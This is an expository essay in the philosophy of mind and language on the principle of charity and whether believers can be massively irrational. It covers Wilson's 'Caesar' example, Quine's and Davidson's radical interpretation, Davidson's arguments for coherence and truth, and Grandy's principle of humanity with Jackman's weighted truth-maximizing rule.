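# Interpretive charity and the limits on attributing widespread irrationality

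## What attributing a belief involves and what is in dispute

The principle of charity requires us to interpret other people as largely rational and as having largely true beliefs. Philosophers of language adopted it in the mid-twentieth century to explain how people work out what a speaker means, and it soon took on a larger role in the philosophy of mind. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett argued, in different ways, that a completely irrational creature could have no beliefs at all. If they are right, nobody can coherently describe a person or a whole population as having beliefs but being irrational in nearly everything. Stephen Stich and other critics replied that people can reason badly in regular and widespread ways and still have beliefs.

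### Propositional attitudes

Philosophers call mental states such as beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each has a proposition as its content, which a speaker can put in a "that" clause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the examples of Galileo, who believes that the earth moves, and Pia, who hopes that it will rain. Pia's neighbour may fear that it will rain, which is a different attitude to the same content. A belief is false if it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire is unsatisfied until the world matches it. Unlike headaches, beliefs can imply or contradict one another, because their contents are propositions.

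An observer cannot see beliefs and has to infer them from behaviour, including speech, but the same behaviour fits many combinations of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example that someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also believes it will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. So a man who leaves the house without one may expect a dry day, enjoy the rain, or think the umbrella is broken. Some beliefs hardly show in behaviour at all. The same entry mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it.

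To attribute beliefs to someone, an observer has to assume something about how that person's attitudes fit together. Suppose that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party. Most people would infer that he now believes she will be there, and would predict that he will stay at home. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show how effortless such reasoning is. The reasoning also assumes that Jay believes what he hears from a decent source and does what he thinks will get him what he wants. Without those assumptions, an observer could not predict what Jay will do from his wish to avoid Sally and the news about the party.

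Attributing one belief to a person involves attributing many others. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, observes that nobody would think a person believes a gun is in the desk drawer without also taking her to believe that guns fire bullets, drawers open, desks are solid and so on. If she denied all of this, it would be unclear whether she was thinking about a gun at all.

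### Wilson's "Caesar"

When people speak, an observer has more evidence about their beliefs but must also interpret their words. N. L. Wilson, the philosopher who named the principle of charity, illustrated the difficulty in 1959 with a man called Charles. Siantonas (2023) reconstructs the case in detail in a doctoral thesis on interpretation. Charles makes five statements containing the name "Caesar": that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, could not stop using the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boudica. The interpreter understands every other word Charles uses but knows no Roman history, and must work out whom Charles means by "Caesar".

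Wilson imagines the interpreter searching all the individuals in the universe for one who fits all five statements. Nobody does. Julius Caesar fits the first four, and another man fits only the fifth, as the husband of Boudica, a British queen who lived about a century after Caesar. Wilson's rule is to pick the individual who makes the most statements true, so "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar.

Charles is still wrong about Boudica. Charity cannot remove every error, because no candidate makes all his statements true. The rule settles which statements are false. The interpreter cannot tell this before deciding whom Charles is talking about. If he means Boudica's husband, for example, one of his statements is true and the other four are false.

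Wilson's rule also does not depend on how well Charles reasons. Siantonas imagines that Charles memorised eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, half of them false, and later happened to forget most of the false ones. His statements would then be mostly true by accident, and the rule would still assign the same referent. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, accordingly distinguishes Wilson's rule, which assigns referents to words, from Davidson's demand that an interpreter find the speaker rational. Many later writers conflated the two.

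Jackman also finds a problem with counting true commitments. Anyone who believes that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one dog, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on without end. Once the interpreter looks beyond the few sentences a speaker utters, "the largest number" of true commitments has no clear sense. Jackman proposes weighting commitments by how firmly the speaker holds them. If she would give up B to keep A on learning that one of them is false, A counts for more. Anyone who claims that most of a person's beliefs are rational faces the same problem and would need a similar weighting.

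### Norms of rationality, and how people fall short of them

Norms of rationality are standards for thought and choice. Four of them recur in the dispute:

- Consistency: a person's beliefs should be capable of being true together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs.
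- Believing what follows from one's beliefs: someone who believes that the library shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday should believe that it is shut today.
- Coherent probabilities: someone who is 70 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and 50 per cent sure that it will not has gone wrong, because the two figures should add up to 100.
- Transitive preferences: someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should not prefer cocoa to tea.

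All four concern the fit between one attitude and another. Kiesewetter and Worsnip call this structural rationality and contrast it with responding well to reasons and evidence. A believer in astrology may be consistent and still have poor grounds for her beliefs. One attraction of the structural norms is that people who otherwise disagree can apply them. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist can agree that his beliefs conflict without agreeing about tax. But they need to interpret Ravi correctly. If he means "unjust" by "illegitimate" and "lawful" by "legitimate", he has not contradicted himself. Charges of irrationality therefore often turn into arguments about interpretation.

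No one can fully meet the norms. Beliefs have infinitely many consequences, and the standard axioms of probability require complete confidence in every logical truth, including those nobody has yet proved. Ordinary judgements of irrationality are more lenient. Gottlob Frege, the German logician, built a system for arithmetic on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent, but Ludwig remarks that this does not show Frege was irrational, since the inconsistency was hard to find. Believing two things that one can see are incompatible is a more serious failure of rationality.

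A person can be wrong without being irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss Lois, who doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. Eating it would be a bad mistake, but her ignorance doesn't make her irrational. Descartes's evil demon extends the point to nearly everything a person believes about her surroundings. The victim reasons flawlessly from experiences that the demon has faked, so her beliefs about her surroundings are rational but mostly false. An irrational belief can also turn out to be true, as when a gambler convinces himself by wishful thinking that his horse will win and it does.

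Ludwig separates Davidson's principle of charity into two principles. Under the coherence principle, an interpreter should find the subject's attitudes largely consistent and reasonable. Under the correspondence principle, she should find the subject's beliefs about the surroundings largely true. Davidson defends the two on different grounds, and someone could accept the first while holding the traditional philosophical view that a demon could deceive a person about most of her surroundings. So showing that a community's beliefs about disease or the weather are mostly false doesn't settle how well its members reason.

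Failures of reasoning also vary in extent. A local error is confined to one occasion, subject matter or kind of task. A systematic error recurs in a predictable direction, within one person or across many. Massive irrationality is a failure to meet the norms of rationality in most of a person's beliefs, inferences and choices.

The psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, a reasoning test, illustrates the difference between local and systematic error. The experimenter lays out four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asks which cards one must turn over to check that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other. The answer is E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. If one tired student overlooks the 4, that is a local error, and it gives no reason to expect the same of the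 next student. But many students turn over E and 5 and leave the 4 alone, which is evidence of systematic error. Ludwig notes that part of this pattern has a more favorable explanation, because people often use "if" in conversation to convey "if and only if", and on that reading it makes sense to turn over the 5.

Results like these are too limited to support the conclusion, drawn by some psychologists, that human beings are not rational animals. To score the answers, the experimenter has to assume that the students understood the instructions, wanted to comply, believed that the cards had two sides and turned over the ones they thought relevant. The experimenter is therefore assuming far more reasonable thought and action than error. Ludwig, borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, likens inferring general irrationality from such failures to inferring that people cannot see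 well because their eyes fall short of some superhuman standard. The comparison is slightly too generous to the students, since solving the card problem does not take superhuman ability. But the inference still fails, because researchers choose puzzles that people get wrong, and puzzles chosen that way are poor evidence about a person's beliefs in general.

### The disputed thesis

The thesis in dispute is that a subject with beliefs cannot be massively irrational. In Ludwig's wording, propositional attitudes can appear only in largely rational patterns, both at a time and over time. This is a claim about what is possible, so someone could reject it and still hold that human beings are in fact mostly sensible. Edward Stein does at least part of this in *Without Good Reason*, where he concludes that whether human beings are rational is a question for cognitive science, which conceptual argument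 cannot settle. A review of the book in Times Higher Education lists the appeal to charity among the ways philosophers attribute rationality too quickly.

The thesis also goes further than the claim that beliefs are subject to norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nick Zangwill's view that it is part of the essence of belief that someone who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, *should* believe Q. A person can be subject to this norm and routinely violate it. According to the disputed thesis, a believer must in fact comply with this norm, and others like it, most of the time.

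The thesis also does not say that all thinkers must accept some particular list of inferences. Stich, following Christopher Cherniak, attacked that idea by imagining people who find easy inferences hard and hard ones easy, compared with everyone else. Ludwig answers that nothing in the story gives these people massively incoherent beliefs, so it does not refute the thesis. He also doubts that the story makes sense, because someone who misses the simplest inferences involving a concept does not have the concept. His first answer is enough by itself. The second will persuade only people who already think that having a concept requires some good reasoning, which is close to what is at issue.

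Ludwig concedes that the thesis does not follow from the fact that beliefs come in groups. A creature could have enough related beliefs to think about guns and drawers and still hold many inconsistent beliefs, or reason ineptly most of the time. To support the thesis further, he asks the reader to imagine a subject whose attitudes grow steadily more incoherent. As they do, it becomes less and less clear that there is an agent at all, though no sharp line marks where agency ends. A critic can accept this description but reply that the subject may still have beliefs, even if observers can no longer tell what they are. Ludwig answers that the point of attributing attitudes is to make sense of behaviour, and that it is idle to suppose there are attitudes that make sense of nothing.

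Jackman describes many critics, including Alvin Goldman, who think that everyday practice refutes charity, because people constantly attribute false and even inconsistent beliefs to one another and are often right to do so. Defenders have responded by revising the principle in different ways. Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity, which tells interpreters to attribute the beliefs and desires one would expect a person to have in the subject's position, errors included. Others kept the demand for truth and rationality but lowered it to a minimum that nearly every speaker meets, and still others treated charity as a rule of thumb with exceptions. These revisions concern three different questions, namely what standard interpreters should apply, how much truth and rationality it requires, and whether it allows exceptions. A case of apparent irrationality bears on the thesis only once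 all three have been answered.

1. Which norm must the subject meet? Someone whose preferences run in a circle may have consistent beliefs, and a finding about probabilities need not carry over to simple deductions.
2. To what degree must she meet it? Graded charity is the view that attribution needs some rationality, well short of perfection. Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that much, so the quarrel is over how far short a subject can fall.
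3. Is meeting the norm a condition on having beliefs, or is looking for rationality merely good practice for interpreters? On the constitutive reading, being largely rational is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. On the methodological reading, charity is advice that evidence can override.

Answers to the last two questions depend in part on what a belief is. Interpretationists, including Davidson and Dennett, hold that the best interpretation of a subject fixes what that subject believes, so a subject cannot have beliefs that every good interpretation would miss. Representationalists, the largest rival group, hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind and playing the right role there. On their view, the format of the representation affects how a mind can hold inconsistent beliefs. Sentences in an inner language can contradict one another,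 but a single inner map cannot put a mountain both north and south of the same river, so a mind that stored its beliefs as maps would need more than one map to be inconsistent.

Wilson's wording fits both answers to the third question. He wanted to know how words connect to things, and he approached this by asking how one would discover what a speaker's name refers to. Siantonas and Jackman both read this method of discovery as a way to explain what makes the name refer as it does. Quine, who brought Wilson's phrase to a wide readership in 1960, used it for a more modest claim, that beyond a certain point a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. This is a judgement about probabilities, so it allows that the speaker is occasionally that silly. The thesis that a believer cannot be massively irrational requires both the constitutive reading and a demanding answer to the question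 of degree.

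## A speaker of an unknown language and Davidson's argument for charity

In Wilson's example, the interpreter understands every word Charles uses except the name "Caesar". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked in *Word and Object* (1960) how a translator could begin if she understood none of a speaker's words. His student Donald Davidson used this question to argue that anyone who speaks a language must be largely rational and largely right about the world.

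### Quine's linguist and the rabbit

Quine called the task radical translation because the translator has no dictionary and no prior knowledge of what the speaker believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives an example in which a translator meets a speaker in the Amazon jungle, who says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", since that is what she would say herself. If she has also worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no, she can test her guess by pointing to other animals and asking "Gavagai?" He answers "Evet" when she points to a rabbit of a different colour and "York" when she points to an owl.

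Her only evidence is which sentences the speaker accepts or rejects and what is happening around him at the time. Quine held that no amount of this evidence settles the translation. A second translator might suspect that the speaker's people recognise only parts of things, and translate "Gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of one, such as an ear, so the speaker's answers fit both translations equally well. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

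The first guess also assumes that the speaker notices rabbits and says yes when he sees them. If he were usually wrong about what was in front of him, or answered at random, the translator could learn nothing from his answers. Commentators disagree about how strong an assumption Quine had in mind. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, compares several readings and tentatively prefers one on which charity limits what attitudes a person can have at all, which is stronger than a judgement of probability.

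### Kurt and "Es regnet"

Quine brought the manuscript of *Word and Object* to Stanford in 1958–59 and invited Davidson to go through it with him (Lepore and Ludwig 2004, *Donald Davidson*). Davidson also considered a speaker of an unknown language, but he set a different task. Quine's translator writes a manual that pairs the speaker's sentences with sentences of another language. Someone who could read neither language might memorise the whole manual without learning what any of the sentences meant. Davidson's interpreter tries to state the conditions under which the speaker's sentences are true. She also relates those sentences to things like rabbits and rain, whereas Quine related them to the stimulation of the speaker's senses.

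Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes Davidson's project as an answer to two questions: what knowledge would enable someone to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without taking facts about meaning for granted? Davidson's example in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) is Kurt, who says "Es regnet". German speakers can tell that he has said it is raining. Davidson asked what would justify that interpretation for someone who started with no German.

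His answer to the first question is a theory of truth, which he modelled on the work of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. It has a finite number of rules for words and for ways of combining them. The interpreter can use these rules to derive a truth condition for each of the infinitely many sentences Kurt could utter. One rule might be that "Schnee" refers to snow and another that "ist weiss" applies to white things. Together they imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

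Davidson allows the interpreter to know, as evidence, which of his own sentences Kurt holds true, or believes to be true. He supposes that she can tell this from Kurt's behaviour before she knows what the sentences mean, much as Quine's translator recognises yes and no. But whether Kurt holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes. He holds "Es regnet" true because it means that it is raining and he believes that it is raining. The interpreter could infer the belief from the meaning, or the meaning from the belief, but at the start she knows neither. Davidson discusses this circle in "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974).

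Davidson had met a problem of the same form in the 1950s, while doing experimental work on decision theory. Whether someone accepts a bet depends on how much she wants the prize and how likely she thinks she is to win, and an observer can't infer either from her choice alone. Lepore and Ludwig report that Davidson found a way to identify both without assuming either, then discovered that the British philosopher Frank Ramsey had already done so in 1926.

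In Kurt's case, the interpreter can get out of the circle using the same inference that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* works through with "Gavagai".

1. She records an observation. Kurt, who belongs to a community of German speakers, holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him at noon on Saturday.
2. She collects many observations like this and generalises. German speakers hold "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near them at that time.
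3. She assumes that their beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true. Since rain prompts them to hold the sentence true, the belief behind it is probably that it is raining.
4. She derives a truth condition. When a German speaker utters "Es regnet", it is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time.
5. She tests this against other sentences that German speakers hold true, and revises it if necessary.

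The assumption of true belief comes in at step 3, and the inference would fail without it. Suppose a rival interpreter thinks "Es regnet" means that the sun is shining, and that German speakers mistakenly believe the sun is shining whenever it rains. Her interpretation fits everything in steps 1 and 2. Only the assumption that people are usually right about the weather counts against it.

Step 5 matters because a truth condition can be correct by luck. Snow is white and grass is green, so it is true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. But a theory with that consequence would have to misinterpret "Schnee" or "weiss", and the mistake would spread to other sentences. If the theory took "Schnee" to refer to grass, it would go wrong as soon as someone pointed at snow and said "Das ist Schnee". An interpreter who took "Es regnet" to mean that there are clouds overhead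 would find Kurt rejecting it on cloudy, dry days. Each correction to the meanings may require a change in the beliefs she attributes, and vice versa. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, she keeps adjusting the two until they reach some sort of equilibrium.

Davidson thought people interpret their neighbours in the same way, though with much more information. When Kurt says something odd, someone who shares his language still has to decide whether he has an odd belief or is using a word in an odd way.

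### The case for the coherence principle

The interpreter must also identify logical words such as "und" and "nicht". She can recognise "und" as "and" only if Kurt generally holds "A und B" true when, and only when, he holds both A and B true. If he regularly accepted "Es regnet und es ist kalt" while rejecting "Es regnet", she would have more reason to doubt her translation of "und" than to conclude that he reasons badly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the interpreter assumes that the speaker follows the laws of logic and uses the logical patterns in his speech to work out the structure of his language. Quine reasoned similarly about peoples said to accept contradictions.

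This supports the coherence principle for simple inferences, but it is much weaker support for the claim that Kurt must reason well in general. After learning what "und" means from Kurt's easy uses of it, the interpreter can find him making mistakes in long arguments that contain the word.

A second argument starts from the holism of belief, the view that a person can have one belief only if she has many related ones, as in the example of the gun in the desk drawer. Ludwig explains that some of these related beliefs are conditions on having the concepts involved. To have the concept of red, a person must know that red is a colour, that surfaces can be red and that a surface seen from one position cannot be two different colours at once. So the argument shows that anyone who has beliefs has a stock of true and mutually consistent ones. But, as Ludwig concedes, it does not show that the person's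 other beliefs fit together.

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, objected that holism makes language impossible to learn. If understanding any part of a language requires understanding the whole, a child would have to learn it all at once, but children learn bit by bit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the main criticisms of Davidson. It is a good objection to a holism that connects every expression with every other, but it is weaker against the claim about the gun, because a child can acquire a modest group of beliefs about guns together without learning everything else.

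Davidson drew a more controversial conclusion from holism, that creatures without language have no beliefs at all. If a dog chases a cat and barks at the foot of an oak, we naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up that tree. But the dog's behaviour does not settle whether it thinks of the thing as a tree, as an oak or in some other way. Davidson argued that an observer who tries to fill in the related beliefs soon reaches some she has no idea how to check, and that without them the first attribution looks doubtful. Lepore and Ludwig mention the reply that human concepts may be too sophisticated to describe what the dog thinks, which would not show that it thinks nothing. They also point out that Davidson needs his conclusion because, if dogs have beliefs, some believers have no speech to interpret, and facts about interpreting speech may not reveal what belief requires in general.

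A third argument develops Ludwig's point that people attribute attitudes to make sense of behaviour. He compares two ways of predicting where a person's body will be at noon tomorrow. Calculating it from her physical constitution and the laws of nature is practically impossible. But if we know she intends to keep a lunch appointment at the faculty club, we can easily predict that she will be there. The prediction relies on her remembering the appointment, knowing where the club is and acting on her intention. If her attitudes had no such connections with one another or with what she did, attributing them to her would not help us predict anything.

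That point is persuasive for chaotic thinking but applies less well to systematic error. If she always underestimates the walk by twenty minutes, her friends can predict her arrival better by attributing that mistake to her than by assuming that she judges distances well. Ludwig allows that assumptions about how rational a person is can help explain what she does. Prediction therefore requires a pattern, but the pattern can include many regular mistakes. Ludwig also claims that the mistakes make sense only as departures from a largely rational background. Her friends still assume that she wants to come to lunch, believes that walking will get her there and sets out when she thinks it is time.

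### The case for the correspondence principle

Coherence cannot tell the interpreter what Kurt is talking about. Someone who believed that the sun was shining whenever it rained could still have consistent beliefs. To rule out the sunshine interpretation of "Es regnet", she has to assume something about how Kurt's beliefs relate to the world. Ludwig finds three versions of this assumption in Davidson's writings:

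- Other speakers largely agree with the interpreter, apart from errors and ignorance that she can explain.
- When a speaker holds a sentence true, it usually is true.
- A speaker's beliefs are largely true, particularly those that respond to the surroundings.

Ludwig argues that only the third version breaks the circle. If Kurt agrees with the interpreter about most things, she still does not know which of their shared beliefs he is expressing. If the sentences he holds true are usually true, she can infer that "Es regnet" is usually true when it rains, but so are "There are clouds overhead" and "Two and two make four", so this does not settle what "Es regnet" means. The third version is about Kurt's beliefs, so it gives her a way to work out their content. When rain regularly prompts a belief, and beliefs of that sort are mostly true, the belief is probably about rain.

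Even the third version is not enough on its own, since rain regularly comes with clouds and wet streets, and a true belief could be about any of these. Ludwig therefore also assumes that other constraints on interpretation narrow the candidates to a single salient condition. Lepore and Ludwig's version of the principle explicitly says that the interpreter must assume that most of the speaker's beliefs about his environment are about the conditions that prompt them, which is a stronger assumption than that those beliefs are true.

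Davidson sometimes described charity as maximising agreement, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this description misleading. In its account, the interpreter imagines herself in the speaker's position and attributes to him the beliefs she would have there, which is close to the principle of humanity. If the speaker, Kurt, is in a windowless room and hears a recording of rain, she should expect him to believe that it is raining. Attributing this false belief to him means disagreeing with him, but it helps her understand him better.

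The two halves of charity can also conflict. Lepore and Ludwig imagine a man who points an elephant gun at his refrigerator door before he opens it. An interpreter who wants to attribute true beliefs to him will suppose he knows the refrigerator contains food, but then his behaviour is bizarre. If she instead supposes he has a false belief about what is inside, his behaviour makes sense and he seems more rational. How she should trade truth against rationality depends on everything else she knows about him, and two interpreters might make this trade-off differently while accounting equally well for all of the evidence.

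Davidson accepted this and called it the indeterminacy of interpretation. He thought it no more alarming than the fact that a thermometer can show the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The comparison is less reassuring when the question is whether someone is irrational. Corresponding Celsius and Fahrenheit readings never conflict, but "he is misinformed about his refrigerator" and "he is behaving absurdly" look like different diagnoses. If both interpretations fit all the evidence, Davidson's view implies that there is no further fact about which is right.

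### Why a speaker's beliefs would have to be mostly true

An interpreter could adopt the correspondence principle as a working assumption and accept that it might be false of some speakers. Davidson argued that it has to be true of all of them. In outline, the argument that Ludwig reconstructs is this:

1. A radical interpreter can correctly interpret any speaker on the basis of public evidence.
2. She could not do this unless the speaker's beliefs about the surroundings were largely true.
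3. So every speaker's beliefs about the surroundings are largely true.

Davidson needs a way to know his first premise, that any speaker is interpretable. Ludwig compares this problem with David Hume's problem of induction. Expecting the future to resemble the past is reasonable only if nature is uniform. It would be circular to argue that nature must be uniform because such expectations are reliable, since the only evidence that they will be reliable in the future is that they have been reliable before. Davidson would face the same difficulty if he supported his premise with examples of successful interpretation, because each of those interpretations already assumed that the speaker was mostly right. He therefore has to support the premise without such examples.

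He tried to do so by reflecting on what language is. People use it to communicate, so others must be able to discover the meanings of their words by observation. As Davidson put it, "public availability is a constitutive aspect of language". If that is enough to establish the first premise, massive error about one's surroundings is impossible. Lepore and Ludwig note that people could still make mistakes, even systematic ones, against a much larger background of true belief. They add that the argument would not show that anyone's beliefs were justified, because a belief can be true without being justified.

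### Objections to the argument

Ludwig and Lepore reject the step from public language to universal interpretability. They agree that a language is a means of communication, so its speakers must be able to understand one another. But speakers could do this even if they could interpret only people with similar beliefs about the environment and a language with similar resources. Davidson needs the stronger claim that any possible speaker could interpret any other, in any circumstances, from public evidence. A community with many false beliefs could have a language that its members understood but outsiders could not work out. The idea of communication doesn't rule this out, so the objection seems to succeed.

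If a thinker deceived by Descartes's demon is possible, she is a direct counterexample to the correspondence principle. A follower of Davidson will deny that her beliefs are mostly false. On Davidson's view, a person's most basic beliefs are about whatever causes them. If the demon has produced all her experiences of rain since birth, her word "rain" refers to whatever the demon does to produce them, and she is usually right when she says "It is raining". This reply is less convincing if the demon took over only yesterday. Her words already had their ordinary meanings, so when she says today that it is raining, she is talking about rain, and there is none.

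Davidson could deal with a recent deception by appealing to the history of a speaker's words, which he thought relevant in any case. He held that if lightning struck a log in a swamp and by chance produced a physical duplicate of a living person, the duplicate would at first have no beliefs, because it had no history of contact with things. The recently deceived thinker has such a history, and most of her beliefs about her earlier life may still be true. So Davidson could admit that she is wrong about today and still deny that most of her beliefs are false. But Lepore and Ludwig observe that the historical requirement does not seem to follow from reflecting on radical interpretation, so it needs a separate argument.

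The interpreter may also be mistaken herself. She attributes to Kurt beliefs that she considers true, so they may merely share an error. Davidson answered this in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983) by imagining an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world and about what causes Kurt to accept his sentences. Interpreting him by the usual method, she would find that he agrees with her about most things. Since all her beliefs are true, most of his must be true.

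An obvious reply is that no such interpreter need exist, and that what she would find if she did is no evidence about Kurt's actual beliefs. Davidson can answer that interpreting Kurt's beliefs does not change them, so if she would correctly find them true, they are true already. But this answer assumes that the usual method would give her the correct result. The method requires her to assume that Kurt is mostly right, so if he is mostly wrong, she will misinterpret him, however much she knows about the weather. The omniscient interpreter therefore gives no new reason to accept the first premise, because anyone who doubts that this method works for every speaker can also doubt that she could use it to interpret Kurt.

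Lepore and the American philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor doubted that real interpreters ever start with as little knowledge as the radical interpreter does. Field linguists know a great deal about human beings before they arrive. They know that Kurt has eyes and ears like theirs, dislikes being soaked and is likely to notice a downpour. Ludwig similarly defends ordinary interpretation by arguing that we can make plausible guesses about what the people we want to understand are thinking, because they belong to our species and live in similar environments. These guesses serve the same purpose as the correspondence principle in step 3 without requiring that all speakers be mostly right.

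Davidson could reply that he never meant to describe what linguists do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, radical interpretation is supposed to reveal what knowledge would make linguistic understanding possible, and it involves no claim about what goes on in an interpreter's mind. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the story is unrealistic, but it does not help him defend the first premise. The best evidence that speakers are interpretable is the success of real interpreters, who use their knowledge of human psychology, so their success does not show that someone without that knowledge could do the same.

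### If only the coherence principle stands

Giving up the correspondence principle may not require giving up the coherence principle, depending on how one supports coherence. In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson's requirement that beliefs be coherent and rational comes from the constraints on a successful radical interpreter, so doubts about whether the radical interpreter has any special authority affect both principles. Ludwig instead supports coherence by reflecting on what it is to have beliefs and act on them. He can therefore agree that some speakers might be uninterpretable to outsiders and still maintain that all speakers must be largely rational.

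If coherence were the only requirement, a whole population could be wrong about most of its surroundings, provided that its members' beliefs fitted together and they acted sensibly on them. They would still need the general beliefs that come with having concepts, such as that red is a colour, but they would learn very little about the world from these. An interpreter would have to work out what these people believed from evidence about how they perceive things and what they have been taught. That evidence could show that they were mistaken about a great deal, and the interpreter would have no general guarantee that it wouldn't.

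Kurt need be only modestly rational for his interpreter to conclude that he believes it is raining. He has to respond to rain when he notices it, use "und" and "nicht" fairly regularly, and usually accept a sentence when he believes what it means. His remarks about the weather don't show whether he can estimate probabilities, rank his preferences consistently or follow a long proof. Davidson claims that failures in these abilities could not extend to most of what Kurt thinks. That claim therefore has to rest on the second and third arguments for coherence, which leave it unclear how much systematic error a believer could have.

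## A guest who mistakes water for a martini

Kurt's interpreter works out what "Es regnet" means by assuming that Kurt is usually right about the weather. In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), the American philosopher Richard Grandy used the example of a remark at a party to argue that an interpreter who looked only for true beliefs would sometimes attribute beliefs the speaker didn't hold.

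Suppose that Paul, who has just arrived, looks at a man holding a martini glass and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is drinking water and is not a philosopher. Another man, out of sight in the garden, is a philosopher and does have a martini. *Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas, 2023) retells the story with a real martini in the first man's glass, but then Paul's description fits both men, whereas with water in the glass it fits only the man in the garden.

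An interpreter who wants Paul's remark to be true should therefore take him to be talking about the man in the garden. But Paul has never seen or heard of that man. Most people would say that Paul is talking about the man in front of him and is mistaken.

Paul's words may be strictly true, because they describe the man in the garden whether or not Paul had him in mind, but that doesn't settle what Paul believes. His belief that somebody at the party has a martini and is a philosopher is true by luck, and both interpretations can include it. They differ on which man Paul takes to be a philosopher.

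### The principle of humanity

Grandy thought the main purpose of translating people's words is to predict what they will do. As Siantonas explains, we could do this best if we already knew all their beliefs and desires, but those are what we are trying to find out. We do know how our own beliefs and desires fit together, so we can use ourselves as a model. If a groom wants to dance with his bride but fears looking clumsy, we can predict that he will probably dance. Siantonas contrasts him with a man who, according to some translation, wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. We would have no idea what this man will do next, so the translation is useless.

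Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter prefers the interpretation on which the relations among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are most like her own, though the beliefs themselves may be very different from hers. Gibson explains that one of these relations is causal, since people generally form beliefs about a physical object only if they have had some contact with it, however indirect. Paul has had no contact with the man in the garden. He can see the other man, and anyone might mistake water in a martini glass for a martini. Grandy concluded that it is better to attribute to Paul "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth".

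This interpretation also gives better predictions. If Paul wants to discuss Kant, he will walk up to the man with the water.

### Jackman's defence of maximizing truth

Wilson's rule, that a name refers to whoever makes the most of the speaker's statements true, goes wrong in a similar case. Gibson imagines that Paul says "John is a philosopher" after mishearing someone call the man nearby "Ron" and describe him as a philatelist. A philosopher called John happens to be in the garden. If this is Paul's only statement about "John", Wilson's rule makes it a true statement about a stranger. If Paul adds that John is standing by the bookcase and has a grey beard, Ron may make more of his statements true. But it seems clear that Paul is talking about Ron even before he adds this.

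Jackman's version of Wilson's rule, which gives firmer commitments more weight, avoids this problem because it also counts assumptions that a speaker never states. Someone who feels drips from an air conditioner may say "It is raining". Counting the drips as rain would make his remark true but falsify his firmer belief that rain does not come from air conditioners. So the rule implies that his remark is false.

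Jackman treats names the same way. If we discover that the person we thought we remembered could not have caused the memory, we usually conclude that we were remembering someone else. This shows that we are committed to memories being of the people who caused them, even if we have never thought about it. Paul presumably has similar commitments, for example that he can see the man he is talking about. Taking him to mean the man in the garden would make one remark true but these commitments false. So the weighted rule can also explain why Paul is talking about the man in front of him.

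Jackman justifies the rule by arguing that we cannot avoid applying it to ourselves. When someone discovers that two of her commitments conflict, she gives up the one she holds less firmly. However much she learned, she would go on interpreting her own words so that her firmest commitments came out true. An interpreter who uses the same rule captures the speaker's own point of view.

We risk attributing to Paul whatever unstated commitments are needed to get the answer we want. But his reactions provide some independent evidence. If someone told him that the man in front of him was a dentist drinking water, he would probably admit his mistake rather than say he had been talking about somebody in the garden.

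Jackman's rule does not compete directly with the principle of humanity. If a hiker meets a bear, an interpreter can predict his fear by imagining herself in his place. She still needs to know what he means by "bear", which Jackman's rule is supposed to determine. The rule does not require a speaker to be mostly right. Suppose someone has fifteen beliefs about "Aristotle", of which seven are true of one man and no more than six are true of anyone else. If the beliefs have equal weight, the name refers to the first man, even though most of them are false of him.

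### Quine, Davidson and Lewis

Siantonas doubts that Quine held the simple truth-maximizing view Grandy attributed to him. Quine mainly wanted translators to avoid attributing absurd or startling errors, and mistaking water for a martini is neither absurd nor startling. Quine also preferred translations on which people say banal things, and a remark about someone Paul can see is more banal than one about a man he has never met.

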